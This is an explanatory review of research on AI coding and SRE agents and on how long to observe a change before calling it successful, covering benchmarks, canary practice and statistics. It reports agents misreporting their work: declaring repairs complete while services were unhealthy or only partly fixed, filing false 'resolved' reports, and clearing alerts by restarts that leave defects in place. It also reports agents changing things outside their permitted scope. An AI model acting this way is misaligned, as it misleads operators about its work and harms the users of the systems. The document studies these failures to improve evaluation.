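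Complete reversals show a less consistent pattern. *Not All Agents Are Equal* (Kraishan, 2026) reports 90-day revert rates of 6.1% for OpenAI's Codex and 14.5% for the coding agent Devin, compared with 11.5% for humans. The rates for three other agents did not differ significantly from the human rate. All these rates are probably too high, because Kraishan counted any commit that looked like a reversal and modified the file that the change had edited most, even if the commit undid something else. Xia and Miller found no significant difference in reverts between lines written by agents and lines written by humans.

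In *Characterizing the Quality Profile of AI-Generated C++ in Production*, Tran, Lewis and colleagues (2026) studied Google's code from April 2025 to April 2026. AI-generated changes failed to build about 1.3 times as often as human ones, but engineers reverted them about 0.9 times as often. The researchers infer that automatic checks and reviewers caught most serious faults early. Their AI category includes code completion as well as the work of agents.

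| Study | Outcome after merging | AI-written | Human-written |
|---|---|---|---|
| Takerngsaksiri and colleagues | Changes needing a verified fix within 30 days | 3.68% | 2.34% |
| Xia and Miller | Lines changed by a bug fix within 180 days | 4.0% | 2.7% |
| Kraishan | Changes followed by a revert within 90 days | 6.1% (Codex) to 14.5% (Devin) | 11.5% |
| Tran and colleagues | Revert rate relative to human code | About 0.9 | 1 |

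The comparisons between agents and humans are sensitive to how researchers measure them. In *Revisiting the Survival of Agent-Attributed Code*, Rahman, Begoug and Shihab (2026) re-ran the methods of five published studies on a single dataset and could change each study's result by altering one measurement choice. Xia and Miller's finding on corrective work, for example, depended on how the researchers classified the purpose of later edits. This makes the 49% figure less certain but does not refute it, since Xia and Miller had checked their classifier against 100 hand-labelled commits and found close agreement. The same sensitivity would be a problem for anyone who wanted to reward agents for code that survives.

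Another weakness is that the datasets behind the studies by Kraishan and by Takerngsaksiri and colleagues include only agent changes submitted as pull requests and end in July 2025. In *Detecting AI Coding Agents in Open Source*, Khosravani and Mockus (2026) found that a count based on pull requests missed 79% of the projects where they had detected Claude Code from its commits.

None of the studies compares how often AI-written and human-written changes cause outages or other production incidents. Counts of fixes and reverts are imperfect substitutes because they require someone to notice a fault and act on it. A disconnected library from *Building to the Test* that nobody uses will never need a fix, so it will count as a success.

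### How long defects take to appear

Takerngsaksiri and colleagues found that half of the fixes seen within 30 days came in the first week, for both agent and human changes. Because their data ended at day 30, it can't be used to calculate what share of all defects appear in the first week. Xia and Miller followed code for longer and also found that fixes accumulated fastest in the first few weeks, then more slowly. Both studies date a defect by its repair, but the fault may have affected users for some time before that, or someone may have found it by reading the code before it did any harm.

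Some effects build up too slowly to be visible in a single day's data. At Google, the computing power used by functions written mostly by AI grew to about 1.31 times its starting level over the year, compared with 1.25 times for mostly human-written functions. Memory use grew to 1.36 times its starting level for the AI-written functions and 1.25 times for the human-written ones. The researchers adjusted for the growth of each application and compared functions with similar amounts of editing, but the two groups of functions may still have done different kinds of work.

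A passing build cannot measure that growth, but an early check could have given some sign of it. Automatic code analysis had already produced 1.39 times as many warnings about unnecessary copying and memory allocation for the AI-generated code. Such warnings identify a likely cause but don't measure its effect. A longer observation period is more useful for effects that accumulate with use, and the right length depends on the effect.

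### The case for relying on early signals

Tests and reviews take little time and effort, and on many tasks they are usually right. Agents completed 95% of BOBA's single requests, and about the same share of merged agent changes had no verified fix within 30 days. Withholding every success claim for a month would delay a lot of sound work to catch a few faults. Google's low revert rate also suggests that early checks stop many bad changes before they reach customers.

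This argument is strongest for small, easily reversed changes whose whole purpose a test can measure. Someone who asks for a corrected date format can accept a passing test of that format. It is weaker when the next task depends on the change, because a 5% error rate that is tolerable for one request becomes a serious problem over twenty connected requests.

Early signals are also less reliable on tasks that agents often fail. In the study by Zeng and colleagues, agents failed 57% of the steps they reported as complete with no known shortcomings, compared with 65% of all steps, so a clean report was only weak evidence of success. How informative it was depended on the model. Claude Opus 5.5 failed 43% of its steps overall but only 26% of those it reported as cleanly finished. For Grok 4.7, the figures were 86% and 82%, so its clean reports provided almost no information.

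The agent can merge the change and report the outcome as pending, which avoids a premature claim without holding up the work. The later check can still be useful if it is not very accurate. When Cuadron and Gupta deliberately marked one in ten of the agents' correct submissions as wrong, chain completion fell by at most two points. About 98% of the repair attempts that followed false alarms left the working code intact.

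## Benchmarks that keep watching after the agent stops

A test that runs when an agent submits its work will miss a fault that returns ten minutes later. A few recent benchmarks leave the repaired system running and grade what happens next. They cover site reliability engineering, the job of keeping live services working, so the agent repairs a running system instead of handing in code.

### How Incident-Arena grades a repair

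*Incident-Arena* (Fu, Drabla and colleagues, 2026) provides the most detailed evidence. It contains 20 repair tasks: 13 on a workplace chat service that the researchers wrote; six on ERPNext, which companies use to manage their business; and one on Saleor, an online shop.

At the start of a trial, the benchmark deploys a fresh copy of the application with one or more faults, and a load generator sends it continuous traffic. In one ERPNext task, the faults are in the database's connection limit and the job queue's settings, and appear only under load. The agent can read the system's metrics and logs and use a limited set of repair tools. It has one hour but can declare the job complete at any time.

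The harness shuts the agent down after the declaration or at the end of the hour. A *soak period* follows, an observation window in which the changed system runs under normal load without further intervention. Here it lasts 180 seconds. It begins at the start of a full traffic cycle, so an agent can't influence the result by choosing when to stop.

The repair has to pass two sets of checks, which Fu and colleagues call gates. The outcome gate measures the proportion of useful requests served, the response time and the error rate during the soak period, and compares them with limits taken from a healthy copy of the application. The safety gate restarts the affected service or repeats the fault's trigger, then checks that the repair is still in place. It also checks that the agent changed only what it was allowed to and left protected data intact. Agents cannot see any of these checks, and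 a program does all the grading without a language model.

The restart saves time. A setting that the agent changed only in a program's memory might work for weeks, until someone restarts the program for an unrelated reason. Restarting it immediately reveals this delayed failure, which would otherwise be very unlikely to occur within three minutes.

A grader of this kind could reject a correct repair because the system needs more than three minutes to recover, or accept a useless one because the fault clears by itself. Fu and colleagues tested for both errors by running a script that applies the reference fix and an agent that does nothing. The script passed all 20 tasks and the idle agent failed all 20.

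Each control ran only once per task, which would not reveal a check that misfires occasionally. The controls also provide little evidence about late repairs, because a fault left active for 40 minutes may do more damage than one that a script repairs promptly, and the system may then need longer to recover.

### What went wrong in the failed trials

Fu and colleagues tested ten models at every available level of reasoning effort, in a total of 3,000 trials. Agents passed 1,139 of them (38%). Averaged over effort levels, GPT-6 Astra had the highest pass rate at 59%, followed by Claude Opus 5.5 at 54%, while Grok 4.7 and Muse Spark 1.3 had the lowest at 26%.

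The service stayed healthy throughout the soak period in 71% of trials, so the outcome gate alone would have made the results look much better. Almost half of those trials failed the safety gate, some because the repair did not survive a restart and others because the agent had changed something it was not supposed to touch.

The researchers also sorted the failures by cause. A single failure can appear in several rows of this table.

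| What the graders found | Failed trials |
|---|---|
| The fault, or damage it had caused, was still present | 809 |
| The repair did not survive a restart or the fault's next trigger | 782 |
| The agent declared completion while the service was still unhealthy | 756 |
| The agent changed something outside its permitted list | 448 |
| The agent never declared completion | 317 |

This classification covers 1,948 failures, 87 more than the pass rates imply, so the counts are approximate.

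Fu and colleagues call the third group "declared too early". Some of these agents had also made a forbidden change or a repair that did not last, but 376 had done neither. The name can mislead, because the rule checks only whether the service was outside its healthy limits when the agent declared success, not whether it would have recovered if the agent had waited. The group therefore includes agents that never looked at the error rate as well as agents that looked a minute too soon.

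Many agents declared success after repairing only part of the problem. Twelve of the tasks contain more than one fault. In 595 trials of those tasks, the agent applied only part of the reference fix. It declared the repair complete in 549 of these trials, but only 15 of the 595 passed. Most of these failures came from missing checks, since an agent that had looked for a second fault could have found it without waiting.

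Some models had the opposite problem. GPT-6 Astra never declared completion in 32% of its failures, compared with 27% in which declaring too early was the main cause. Anyone training agents to withhold success claims would have to watch for this, because an agent can avoid false reports by never reporting anything. In 8 of the 325 trials that ended without a declaration, the agent had repaired the system.

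### Whether waiting would have helped

The strongest apparent evidence for waiting comes from agents that had found the right repair. The agent applied every part of the reference fix in 1,638 of the 2,967 trials with a usable record of its actions. Only 966 of those 1,638 trials (59%) passed.

Of the 672 failed trials, Fu and colleagues count 340 that failed only the outcome gate. Nearly all the others failed a safety check, often because the agent later spoiled its own repair. In 145 trials the agent moved a maintenance job to a time that was still unsafe, and in 38 it set a limit on database connections correctly, then raised it beyond the permitted maximum.

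The researchers conclude that agents are held back mainly by not knowing when to stop. But for most of the 340 agents, waiting a few more minutes before declaring success probably would not have been enough.

In some trials, the system only needed more time because a queue was still draining or a restart was still in progress. More often, the fault had left damage that the fix did not remove, such as duplicate records or a large backlog. Most of the 340 systems never returned to healthy limits during the soak period, which was a three-minute wait, so an agent that paused for three minutes before declaring success would usually have left the system in the same condition. A longer pause might clear a backlog but would not remove duplicate records.

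An agent would have had a better chance if it had used the remaining time to check the service. Half of the agents made their first correct change within 3.3 minutes, and they usually made the others almost immediately afterward, so plenty of the hour was normally left. By watching response times and errors under load, an agent could have seen that the service was still unhealthy and started clearing the damage. The study didn't test agents that were required to do this, so it can't show how many of the 340 would have succeeded.

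The number 340 is uncertain. A separate table of gate results covers all 3,000 trials, not just those with the full fix, yet it lists only 246 that failed on outcome alone. Those 246 come from seven of the 20 tasks, and the Saleor task accounts for 91 of them. If all 340 had passed, the overall pass rate would have risen by about 11 percentage points, or by 8 if the lower count is right.

Among agents with the full fix in place, those that took longer to declare success after their last correct change passed less often. At first, this seems to be evidence against waiting.

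| Time from last correct change to declaration | Trials | Pass rate |
|---|---|---|
| Less than 2 minutes | 441 | 71.7% |
| 2 to 10 minutes | 782 | 59.9% |
| 10 minutes or more | 143 | 18.6% |

Differences between tasks do not explain this. Twelve tasks had enough trials for a separate comparison, and on eleven of them the agents that declared within two minutes did better than those that took at least five. The average difference was 20 percentage points.

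However, the agents chose their own delays, probably based in part on what they saw. An agent that sees healthy readings has a reason to stop, while one that sees high error rates keeps working and may never solve the problem. A long delay would then be a sign of trouble. The same reasoning applies to checks that only read the system's state. Agents that made nine or more of these checks after the fix passed 52% of the time, compared with 63% for agents that made fewer than five, but the checks themselves are unlikely to have damaged the system.

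The agent often kept making changes during the delay instead of waiting. In 931 trials it made further changes after completing the fix, and 53% of these passed, compared with 70% of the 638 trials in which it left the system alone. This is consistent with Fu and colleagues' view that agents should verify the repair under load and otherwise leave it untouched. To measure the effect of waiting alone, researchers would need to assign the delay at random and prevent further changes during it.

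More reasoning made little difference. For the eight models with five effort settings, the pass rate rose from 39.2% at the lowest setting to 43.8% at the highest, while the average cost of a trial rose from $1.46 to $3.38. The 95% interval for the change in pass rate runs from -4.8 to +13.8 points, so the true effect could be zero. More reasoning can help an agent interpret the readings it has, but it can't reveal how the system will behave a few minutes later. The agents also had no clock to consult and usually had to rely on timing signals from the environment, which makes it harder to watch for a set period.

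### A fault that came back every second

A smaller experiment by Fu and colleagues isolates the early check more cleanly. They took one ERPNext task and added a process, out of the agent's reach, that re-applied the database fault about once a second, so no repair could last. The agent had to use a reporting tool to state whether it had resolved the fault, and the grader accepted "resolved" as enough to pass the diagnosis part of the task. Only the outcome checks could prevent an agent from passing with a false report.

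The researchers ran one combination of model and harness 17 times each on the original and altered tasks. On the original, the agent repaired the fault and correctly reported it resolved in all 17 runs. On the altered task, it reported the fault resolved in 11 runs and unresolved in 6. The outcome checks rejected all 11 false reports.

The logs show that in each of those 11 runs, the agent tried a test write to the database, which succeeded in the brief interval before the fault returned. The agent then reported success without having seen that the fault persisted, so it was not concealing the fault.

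These agents tested the right operation and read the result correctly, unlike the agent in Anthropic's monitoring case, which searched for only one error name. But they mistakenly treated one successful write as evidence of a lasting repair. A second write a couple of seconds later would have failed. Such a short wait would have been enough here because the fault returned so quickly, but a fault that returns once a night requires a much longer one.

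The experiment does not show how common the mistake is. With only 17 runs, the true rate for this configuration could plausibly be anywhere from about 40% to 85%, and other models might behave differently. Faults that return every second are also unusual. Fu and colleagues present the result as evidence that their grader works rather than as a measurement of agents, and they left the altered task out of the published benchmark. Still, the same agent, using the same tool, reported accurately in all 17 runs of the original task, where one check was enough to establish the truth.

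### InfraBench's later checks

A repair can also leave behind work unrelated to whether the service responds. *InfraBench* (Gao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 combinations of agent software and model on 12 infrastructure tasks, such as recovering a damaged database, setting up a distributed storage system and turning a server back on remotely. Each combination had three attempts at each task, usually with a limit of 30 minutes.

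The design has four gates:

- The immediate gate compares the system before and after the agent's work, to see whether the agent did what the user asked.
- The live gate applies continuous traffic or repeated probes, to detect a slow decline or loss of service.
- The restart gate restarts the service or machine and checks whether the new settings persist.
- The decommission gate checks that the agent has removed temporary resources and left no trace of the incident.

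Each task uses only the gates that suit it, and the current tasks use some gates more than others. Gao and colleagues therefore sorted the individual checks into three categories, applying a fixed rule to the checks' descriptions. Agents passed 91.5% of functional checks (1,276 of 1,395), which cover the immediate repair and the service's behaviour. They passed 80.9% of durability checks (131 of 162), which test whether the repair survives a restart or a reapplied configuration, and 38.9% of cleanup checks (189 of 486).

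The three categories contain different checks from different tasks, and nobody followed one group of repairs from the first category to the last. These numbers therefore do not show a decline over time, in which nine repairs in ten work at first, eight last and four end up fully clean. If the tasks with cleanup checks are harder, part of the drop comes from the choice of tasks.

The cleanup figure is especially fragile because it depends on two tasks. In one, agents had to correct the settings of Slurm, a program that schedules jobs on shared computers. They passed 188 of 432 cleanup checks. The other reproduces an incident at a university computing centre that used Pelican, a system for sharing research data between institutions. Agents passed 1 of its 54 cleanup checks.

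The Pelican incident began when the centre rebuilt a server. Its new identity no longer matched the entry in a central registry, which blocked users from getting their data. To complete the task, an agent had to restore trust between the server and the registry, get the dependent services working, and close the incident. Some agents saw that the registry listed the server as "approved" and stopped there, without comparing the keys behind that status. Others repaired the trust problem but made another server unreachable. The best attempts usually passed 14 of the 15 checks but left a marker showing the incident as still open.

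That marker was already there when the agent finished, and waiting would not have removed it, so the failure reflects a missing check and is not evidence for or against an observation window. The instructions may be partly responsible. The tasks include constraints that operators take for granted but benchmark instructions seldom mention, and since 53 of 54 attempts failed the same check, some agents may not have been able to tell that closing the incident was part of the job.

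The durability results are more relevant to delayed effects, although there are only 162. In the network-repair task, an agent could fix the running system without saving the new configuration, so the next restart could undo the repair. In a storage task, the cluster's visible health could improve while a hidden setting continued to slow its recovery. Gao and colleagues found hidden settings of this kind in the work of 15 of the 18 combinations. They say the common cause was stopping at a visible sign of success without checking what remained to be done.

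Average scores can hide these failures because InfraBench gives partial credit. Claude Fable 5, the highest-scoring model, averaged 89.2% but completed only 77.8% of its attempts perfectly. The difference comes from partly completed repairs, which an operator would still have to finish.

### Benchmarks that grade the moment of stopping

Older benchmarks in this field usually stop grading when the agent stops. *ITBench* (Jha, Arora and colleagues, 2025) gives the agent the goal of clearing the alerts that reported the incident. It judges success at the step when the agent stops, *t*\* = min{*t* : *a*ₜ = ⊥}, where *a*ₜ is the agent's action at step *t* and ⊥ is the action of stopping. The agent succeeds if the system is in the goal state at *t*\*, and nothing that happens afterwards can change the score.

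A cleared alert can be very weak evidence that a fault has been repaired. *SREGym* (Clark, Su and colleagues, 2026) reports that an agent could "solve" 8 of ITBench's 18 repair problems by repeatedly restarting parts of the application, which clears the alert but leaves the defect in place. In production, such an agent would report success, and the alert could return as soon as the defect caused trouble again.

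According to Fu and colleagues, AIOpsLab, another early benchmark, passes a repair if every service is up when the agent finishes. A repair would therefore pass even if a service was running slowly or about to fail again. Artificial Analysis and IBM's *ITBench-AA* (2026) grades the agent's diagnosis of an incident from recorded evidence, so there is no repair to watch.

SREGym, which has 90 problems on live systems, is stricter. When the agent submits its repair, the benchmark uses users' requests and the servers' state to check whether the fault is gone and the system is healthy again. Fu and colleagues classify SREGym as having no later re-check because its description of the test doesn't mention a waiting period. Clark and colleagues do say elsewhere that some of their problems need a grader that "keeps observing the system to distinguish recovery from relapse", but they don't say how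 long it observes.

Those problems involve *metastable failures*, in which a brief disturbance pushes a system into a bad state that then sustains itself. One example uses a hotel-booking application under heavy load. Its components give up on a request after 50 milliseconds and retry it up to 30 times. A short burst of extra work on the processors makes requests time out, and the retries add load that makes more requests time out. The application stays overloaded after the burst ends. Restarting it clears the retries, but if the agent leaves the underlying conditions in place, another burst could start the same cycle. A single healthy reading after the restart therefore could not show whether the agent had fixed those conditions.

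The table compares the five benchmarks in which agents repair live systems.

| Benchmark | When a repair counts as successful | Later re-check |
|---|---|---|
| AIOpsLab | Every service is up | None described |
| ITBench | The alert has cleared when the agent stops | None |
| SREGym | The fault has gone and the system is healthy | Continued observation for some problems, length not stated |
| InfraBench | The system passes the task's own checks | Continuous traffic, a restart or both, depending on the task |
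| Incident-Arena | Traffic is healthy and the repair is safe and lasting | 180 seconds of traffic, plus a restart or a repeat of the trigger |

SREGym also provides some evidence that agents benefit from looking again before they submit. After giving a wrong diagnosis, agents still repaired between 22% and 62% of systems, without being told that the diagnosis was wrong. Clark and colleagues observed that some of these agents noticed that the failure persisted, formed a new theory and tried again. With Claude Sonnet 4.6, Stratus, an agent built for this kind of work, made an average of 3.8 repair attempts after a wrong diagnosis and 1.9 after a correct one. This combination also had the highest repair rate in the study, 78.5%, which the researchers attribute to Stratus's ability to undo a failed repair and try another.

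The agents in that study also paused deliberately, for example by calling a "sleep" command, in roughly 3% to 6% of their tool calls. They could evidently wait briefly when they saw a reason to, but these pauses all took place within a session, while they still had access to the system.

Incident-Arena and InfraBench remove the agent before their later checks begin, so if its repair fails those checks, the agent never finds out and cannot correct its report. Both benchmarks grade the state of the system and give no credit for reporting that the outcome is still unknown.

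## How long to watch before calling a change successful

A few companies that deploy software many times a day have published rules for how long to watch each change. Their waits run from an hour to several days, compared with the 180-second soak in Incident-Arena.

### Canaries, bake time and automatic rollback

Clare Liguori described Amazon's rules in a 2020 article, *Automating safe, hands-off deployments*, which AWS (2021) reprinted in comments to the US standards agency NIST. Each stage of a deployment begins with "one box", usually a single machine or container that handles at most 10% of the requests in its area. If nothing goes wrong, the pipeline extends the change to the rest of that area, and then to groups of regions that AWS calls waves. The first wave covers a region with little traffic, which limits the damage from a bad change. The second covers a busy region, where customers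 are very likely to use all the new code.

The pipeline monitors its alarms for a period after each stage, called *bake time*, before moving the change further. A typical pipeline waits at least one hour after each one-box stage, 12 hours after the first regional wave, and two to four hours after each later wave. It also waits for a minimum number of events, such as 100 requests to a particular function. With these waits, a change takes four or five business days to reach every region, or longer for large or critical services.

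The alarms cover errors, response times, and processor, memory and disk use. If one fires, the pipeline automatically restores the previous version. The one box also has its own alarms because its errors are easy to miss in the total. In Google's example, a canary that serves 5% of traffic and fails 20% of its requests raises the error rate of the whole service to only 1%.

Google advises teams to make a canary large and long enough to handle a representative sample of requests, but sets no standard number of hours. A canary run at a quiet time of day will probably miss performance faults, which typically appear only under heavy load. Each metric also has to cover a period no longer than the canary. A team that judges a 30-minute canary by errors per hour will count errors from before the canary started.

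According to Spotify's *What is a Canary Release?*, a canary on 1% of traffic can reveal a fivefold rise in crashes or a 200-millisecond delay, but not subtler effects, and usually lasts from a few hours to a day. Davidovich and Chamley report in *Canary analysis* that the navigation company Waze estimates canaries can prevent a quarter of all incidents on its services. Dauginis and Chen report in *Deployment Confidence in Era of AI Coding* that more than 80% of service releases at CloudKitchens go through a canary, and they present this as a safeguard as AI writes more of the code.

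### What a clean window is worth

None of these rules states how much doubt remains after the wait. A simple probability model can put a number on it. Let *F*(*W*) be the share of faulty changes whose fault shows within a window of length *W*, in the measurements that someone is watching. A faulty change then has a clean window with probability 1 − *F*(*W*). If π is the probability of a fault before anyone looks, and a sound change always has a clean window, Bayes' rule gives the probability of a fault after a clean window:

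π(1 − *F*(*W*)) / [π(1 − *F*(*W*)) + 1 − π]

The simplest case is a fault that appears at a constant rate λ, such as a crash that depends on two requests arriving together. For such faults, *F*(*W*) = 1 − exp(−λ*W*).

Suppose the fault appears every six hours on average, so λ is 1/6 per hour. Watching for one hour catches 1 − exp(−1/6), or about 15% of such faults, and watching for 18 hours catches 1 − exp(−3), or about 95%. If one change in five is faulty, an hour with no sign of the fault lowers the probability that the change is faulty from 20% to only 17.5%, while 18 such hours lower it to 1.2%. Six minutes of watching, which preceded the "healthy" report in Anthropic's monitoring case, would catch less than 2% of these faults.

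| Clean window | Faults caught | Remaining probability, starting from 5% | Starting from 20% | Starting from 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 15% | 4.3% | 17.5% | 45.8% |
| 6 hours | 63% | 1.9% | 8.4% | 26.9% |
| 18 hours | 95% | 0.3% | 1.2% | 4.7% |
| 24 hours | 98% | 0.1% | 0.5% | 1.8% |

The right observation window therefore depends on how reliable the agent is at the task. If an agent gets half its changes wrong, a change must run for almost 18 hours without a problem before it warrants as much confidence as a brand-new change from an agent with a 5% error rate.

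Each extra hour of watching is also less likely to reveal a fault than the one before. If a change starts with a 20% probability of having a fault, the first hour reveals one in about one change in 33. Among changes that still look clean after 18 hours, the next hour reveals a fault in about one in 530.

Similar arithmetic works for counts of events. If each request fails independently with probability *p*, then *n* requests all succeed with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ. That probability falls to 5% when *p* is about 3/*n*, so *n* successful requests give 95% confidence that the failure rate is below about 3/*n*. Statisticians call this the *rule of three*. AWS's example of 100 requests is a reasonable check that the new code has run, but 100 successes rule out only failure rates above about 3%. Ruling out a failure rate of one in a thousand takes about 3,000 successful requests.

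The billing job goes wrong one night in ten, so even without a repair it would run cleanly for ten nights in a row 35% of the time. It takes 29 clean nights to bring that chance below 5%. Counting invoices instead of nights doesn't shorten the wait if the job fails for a whole night at a time. One night could produce 5,000 invoices, but they would all succeed or fail together, so they count as one observation.

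### When hours are the wrong unit

The constant-rate formula doesn't fit a fault that can show only at certain times. For a job that runs at 02:00, *F*(*W*) stays at zero until the job runs and then jumps. A twelve-hour watch would miss the run if it started at 09:00 but include it if it started at 18:00. For systems that process work in batches, Google says the canary should last at least as long as one unit of work. Running the job early on artificial data can shorten the wait, but Google warns that doing this on a billing system could charge real customers.

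The formula also fails for slow leaks. A program that loses a little memory with each request works normally until the memory runs out, perhaps after several days. A first day without crashes is almost worthless as evidence that it won't crash later, but its memory use may already be rising, so the agent should track that as well as crashes. Frequent deployments can hide a leak because each one restarts the program. The crash may then come during a holiday week, when nobody deploys anything.

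Faults that affect few users can take a long time to appear, even when they occur at a constant rate. Suppose a fault affects one request in 10,000, all from an old model of phone. By the rule of three, the canary has to handle about 30,000 requests for a 95% chance of the fault appearing at least once. If the service receives 10,000 requests an hour and the canary takes 10% of them, that takes 30 hours. In a one-hour canary, the fault has less than a 10% chance of appearing. A larger canary would be quicker but would expose more people to the fault. Sending the canary a larger share of the traffic from old phones would help only if someone had already thought of those phones.

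A service with little traffic has the same problem for every fault. In all these cases, the window should be measured in events or cycles, such as 30,000 requests or five runs of the job. A minimum time is still useful where load matters, so that the window includes a busy period.

### How long real defects stay hidden

Research on *just-in-time defect prediction* provides measurements over much longer periods. This research trains programs to flag risky code changes as soon as developers commit them. The programs learn from past changes labelled "clean" or "defect-inducing", but nobody can know on the day of a change that it is clean. Researchers call the delay before the true label is known *verification latency*.

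Cabral, Minku and colleagues, in *Class Imbalance Evolution and Verification Latency in Just-in-Time Software Defect Prediction*, measured how long after a change the defects it caused came to light in ten open-source projects. The delay ranged from 1 day to 4,210 days (about eleven and a half years), and the project medians ranged from 15 to 416.5 days. The researchers chose a waiting time of 90 days, after which a change with no known defect counts as clean. A longer wait would give more accurate labels, but the examples might be out of date by the time they arrived, because the kinds of change that cause defects shift as a project develops.

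A 90-day window still misses many defects. In six of the ten projects, the median delay was longer than 90 days, so people found more than half of the known defects after the window closed. But in the Fabric8 project, between half and three-quarters of the known defects appeared in time. About 20% of that project's changes caused a defect, so by the formula above, a change that showed no defect for 90 days would still have a 6% to 11% chance of containing one.

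The measurements also show that a constant rate describes a mixture of faults poorly. At a constant rate, three-quarters of all faults appear within twice the median delay. In the ten projects, reaching three-quarters took between about 2.5 and 9.3 times the median. Some faults appear almost immediately and others stay hidden for years, so a clean first day is evidence mainly against the quick ones. If half the faults in the worked example took an average of 600 hours to appear instead of six, the probability of a fault after 18 clean hours would be 11% rather than 1.2%.

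These delays probably overstate how long an effect takes to become visible, because they run until someone has reported and fixed the defect. Measuring them also requires tracing each fix back to the change that caused the defect, which is unreliable. In *One Strategy Does Not Fit All*, Tran, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) applied two common tracing methods to the same OpenSSL security fix and got different results for which change was the cause.

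Cabral and Minku's *Towards Reliable Online Just-in-time Software Defect Prediction* uses a labelling rule that would also suit an agent's reports. The rule labels a change "defect-inducing" on the day someone finds a defect in it, or "clean" if nobody finds one within the waiting time. If a defect turns up later, the researchers add the change to the training data again with the corrected label. An agent's success claim could be provisional in the same way, although a label that may still change is awkward to use as a reward.

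Active checking can replace some of the waiting. *A Practical Human Labeling Method for Online Just-in-Time Software Defect Prediction* (Song, Minku and colleagues, 2023) tested a procedure in which developers inspect flagged changes soon after making them, and only unflagged changes go through the waiting period. In experiments on data from 14 projects, the earlier labels improved predictions significantly if the inspections were accurate and numerous enough. Inspecting only the changes most likely to be defective cut the effort by about half without making the predictions worse.

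### Looking more than once

An agent with an 18-hour window will probably check the system several times. The extra checks do no harm if the fault is unmistakable whenever it appears. But most measurements are noisy. Error rates and response times differ slightly between a canary and the rest of the service even when both run the same software, so engineers use a statistical test to decide whether a difference is real.

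A test at the usual 5% level raises a false alarm in 5% of comparisons where nothing is wrong, if the engineer runs it once. With ten independent looks, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%. Repeated looks at a growing dataset share data, so the increase is smaller, but Spotify puts the rate at around 14% for five looks. Watching more metrics has a similar effect. Twelve independent metrics, each tested once, would raise at least one false alarm 46% of the time. Google advises using no more than about a dozen metrics, partly because engineers stop trusting a canary that often raises false alarms.

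Netflix's engineers found that developers were repeatedly running tests designed to be run once. In *Rapid Regression Detection in Software Deployments through Sequential Testing*, Lindon, Sanden and Shirikian (2022) measured the effect in 100 simulations, each comparing two identical streams of data. They ran each test after every new pair of observations, up to 5,000 per stream. Two standard tests raised false alarms in 64 and 57 of the simulations. A *sequential test*, which allows repeated checks, raised none. *Anytime-Valid Inference in Conjoint Experiments* (2026) reports the same pattern in simulated surveys checked after every ten respondents.

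Sequential tests require stronger evidence at each look than an ordinary test would. In an ordinary test, the probability that the *p*-value falls to α or below by chance is at most α, but only at one sample size chosen in advance. Johari and Pekelis (2015), in *Always Valid Inference*, define *p*-values that have at most an α probability of falling that low by chance at any point during monitoring. An engineer can then look as often as she likes and stop as soon as the *p*-value falls to α or below.

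The freedom to check results at any time makes each estimate less precise. Suppose a team wants to know what share of videos start within any given time. With 1,000 observations, the ordinary formula in the Netflix study gives a 95% margin of error of about 4.3 percentage points, and the sequential formula gives about 8.7. Reaching the narrower margin with the sequential formula takes roughly four times as much data.

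Large faults still show up quickly. In one Netflix canary, the sequential test detected slower video starts after about 65 seconds. In another, it detected a fall in successful starts after 11 seconds. Lindon and colleagues estimate that the company's existing tests would have taken 30 minutes or more.

A test that hasn't raised an alarm has not shown that the change is safe. A test that stops only when it finds a difference will usually run forever if there is none. Lindon and colleagues added a second stopping rule. The developer states the largest difference that would not matter in practice, and the test also ends once it can rule out anything larger. An agent that stopped on this rule could support a specific claim, such as that any slowdown is below the developer's limit, which it could not do by checking until one reading looked healthy and reporting that reading.

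Spotify's *Choosing a Sequential Testing Framework* recommends choosing a sequential test based on whether data arrives in batches or continuously, and whether one can estimate the experiment's maximum sample size.

An agent needs to wait until the relevant events can occur before applying a statistical test, because no test can detect an effect that hasn't happened yet. Slow data can also weaken the test. Lindon and colleagues note that a canary on a rarely used device runs for so long that people's viewing habits change in the meantime, which violates an assumption of their method. They say it is unclear how much this would weaken the protection against false alarms, since the change affects both versions equally.

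### What waiting costs

Waiting is useful only if someone or something is observing the change's effects. According to the Amazon Builders' Library, Amazon found that its code took 16 days to reach production, and almost 14 of those days were spent waiting for people to start builds, deployments and tests. That delay produced no evidence about whether the code worked.

Delay carries risk even when a team is watching closely. Brooker (2022) points out that deploying software also reduces risk, because it lets a team correct known flaws. If a security fix takes five days to reach every region, some customers remain exposed for five days. AWS shortens the bake time for urgent changes, but its most senior engineers must first review the code, the urgency and the risk. The team then watches the deployment in person and keeps other changes in the pipeline to a minimum.

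Other work can usually continue during the wait. AWS developers move on to the next task after merging, and when one set of changes moves to the next stage, another set takes its place. This also keeps changes from piling up into one large, risky deployment. Each set still needs its own wait, and AWS's *REL08-BP05 Deploy changes with automation* lists rapid follow-on deployments without bake time as a bad practice.

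The hardest drawback of watching longer to avoid is that it becomes difficult to tell which change caused an effect. Google strongly advises running one canary at a time, because overlapping canaries can contaminate each other's results. A team that releases 20 times a day would then have at most 72 minutes to watch each release. Agents reduce that time further by producing more changes. Tran and colleagues' study of vulnerability labels notes that GitHub was processing 275 million commits a week by early April 2026, a rate that would bring the year's total to about 14 times that of 2025.

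A longer window leaves more time for something else to change. This makes it risky to compare a service before and after a deployment, because a Monday release would mean comparing weekend traffic with weekday traffic. Google prefers to compare the canary, the part of the service that gets the change first, with the rest of the service over the same hours, so that changes in traffic affect both. This comparison is imperfect too, because the two groups often share a database, and a bad canary can slow both down.

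The comparison also ends when the new version reaches every machine. To judge an effect that takes weeks to appear, a team has to keep a small group of machines on the old version or rely on before-and-after data. Without such a group, an agent that has watched the billing job for a month can report that the double charges stopped after its repair, but it can't be sure the repair was the cause if, for example, another team replaced the payment service that month.

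## How an agent can wait and come back to check

An agent that repairs the billing job at noon and promises to compare charges with invoices at 09:00 can't keep that promise by itself, because its message ends the loop. Another program has to start a new turn, and the agent then needs a record of what it was waiting for. By late 2026, Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, offered several ways to provide both, some of which other coding agents share. *Goal Implementation* (Rais, 2026) reports that OpenAI's Codex and an agent called Hermes can also keep working across turns until they meet a stated goal.

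### Monitors

A monitor lets the agent react fastest. According to Anthropic's *Tools reference*, the agent writes a small script, for example to follow a log file, and the harness runs it in the background. Each line the script prints goes back to the agent, which can respond at once. The agent still has its whole conversation, so it knows what it changed and why.

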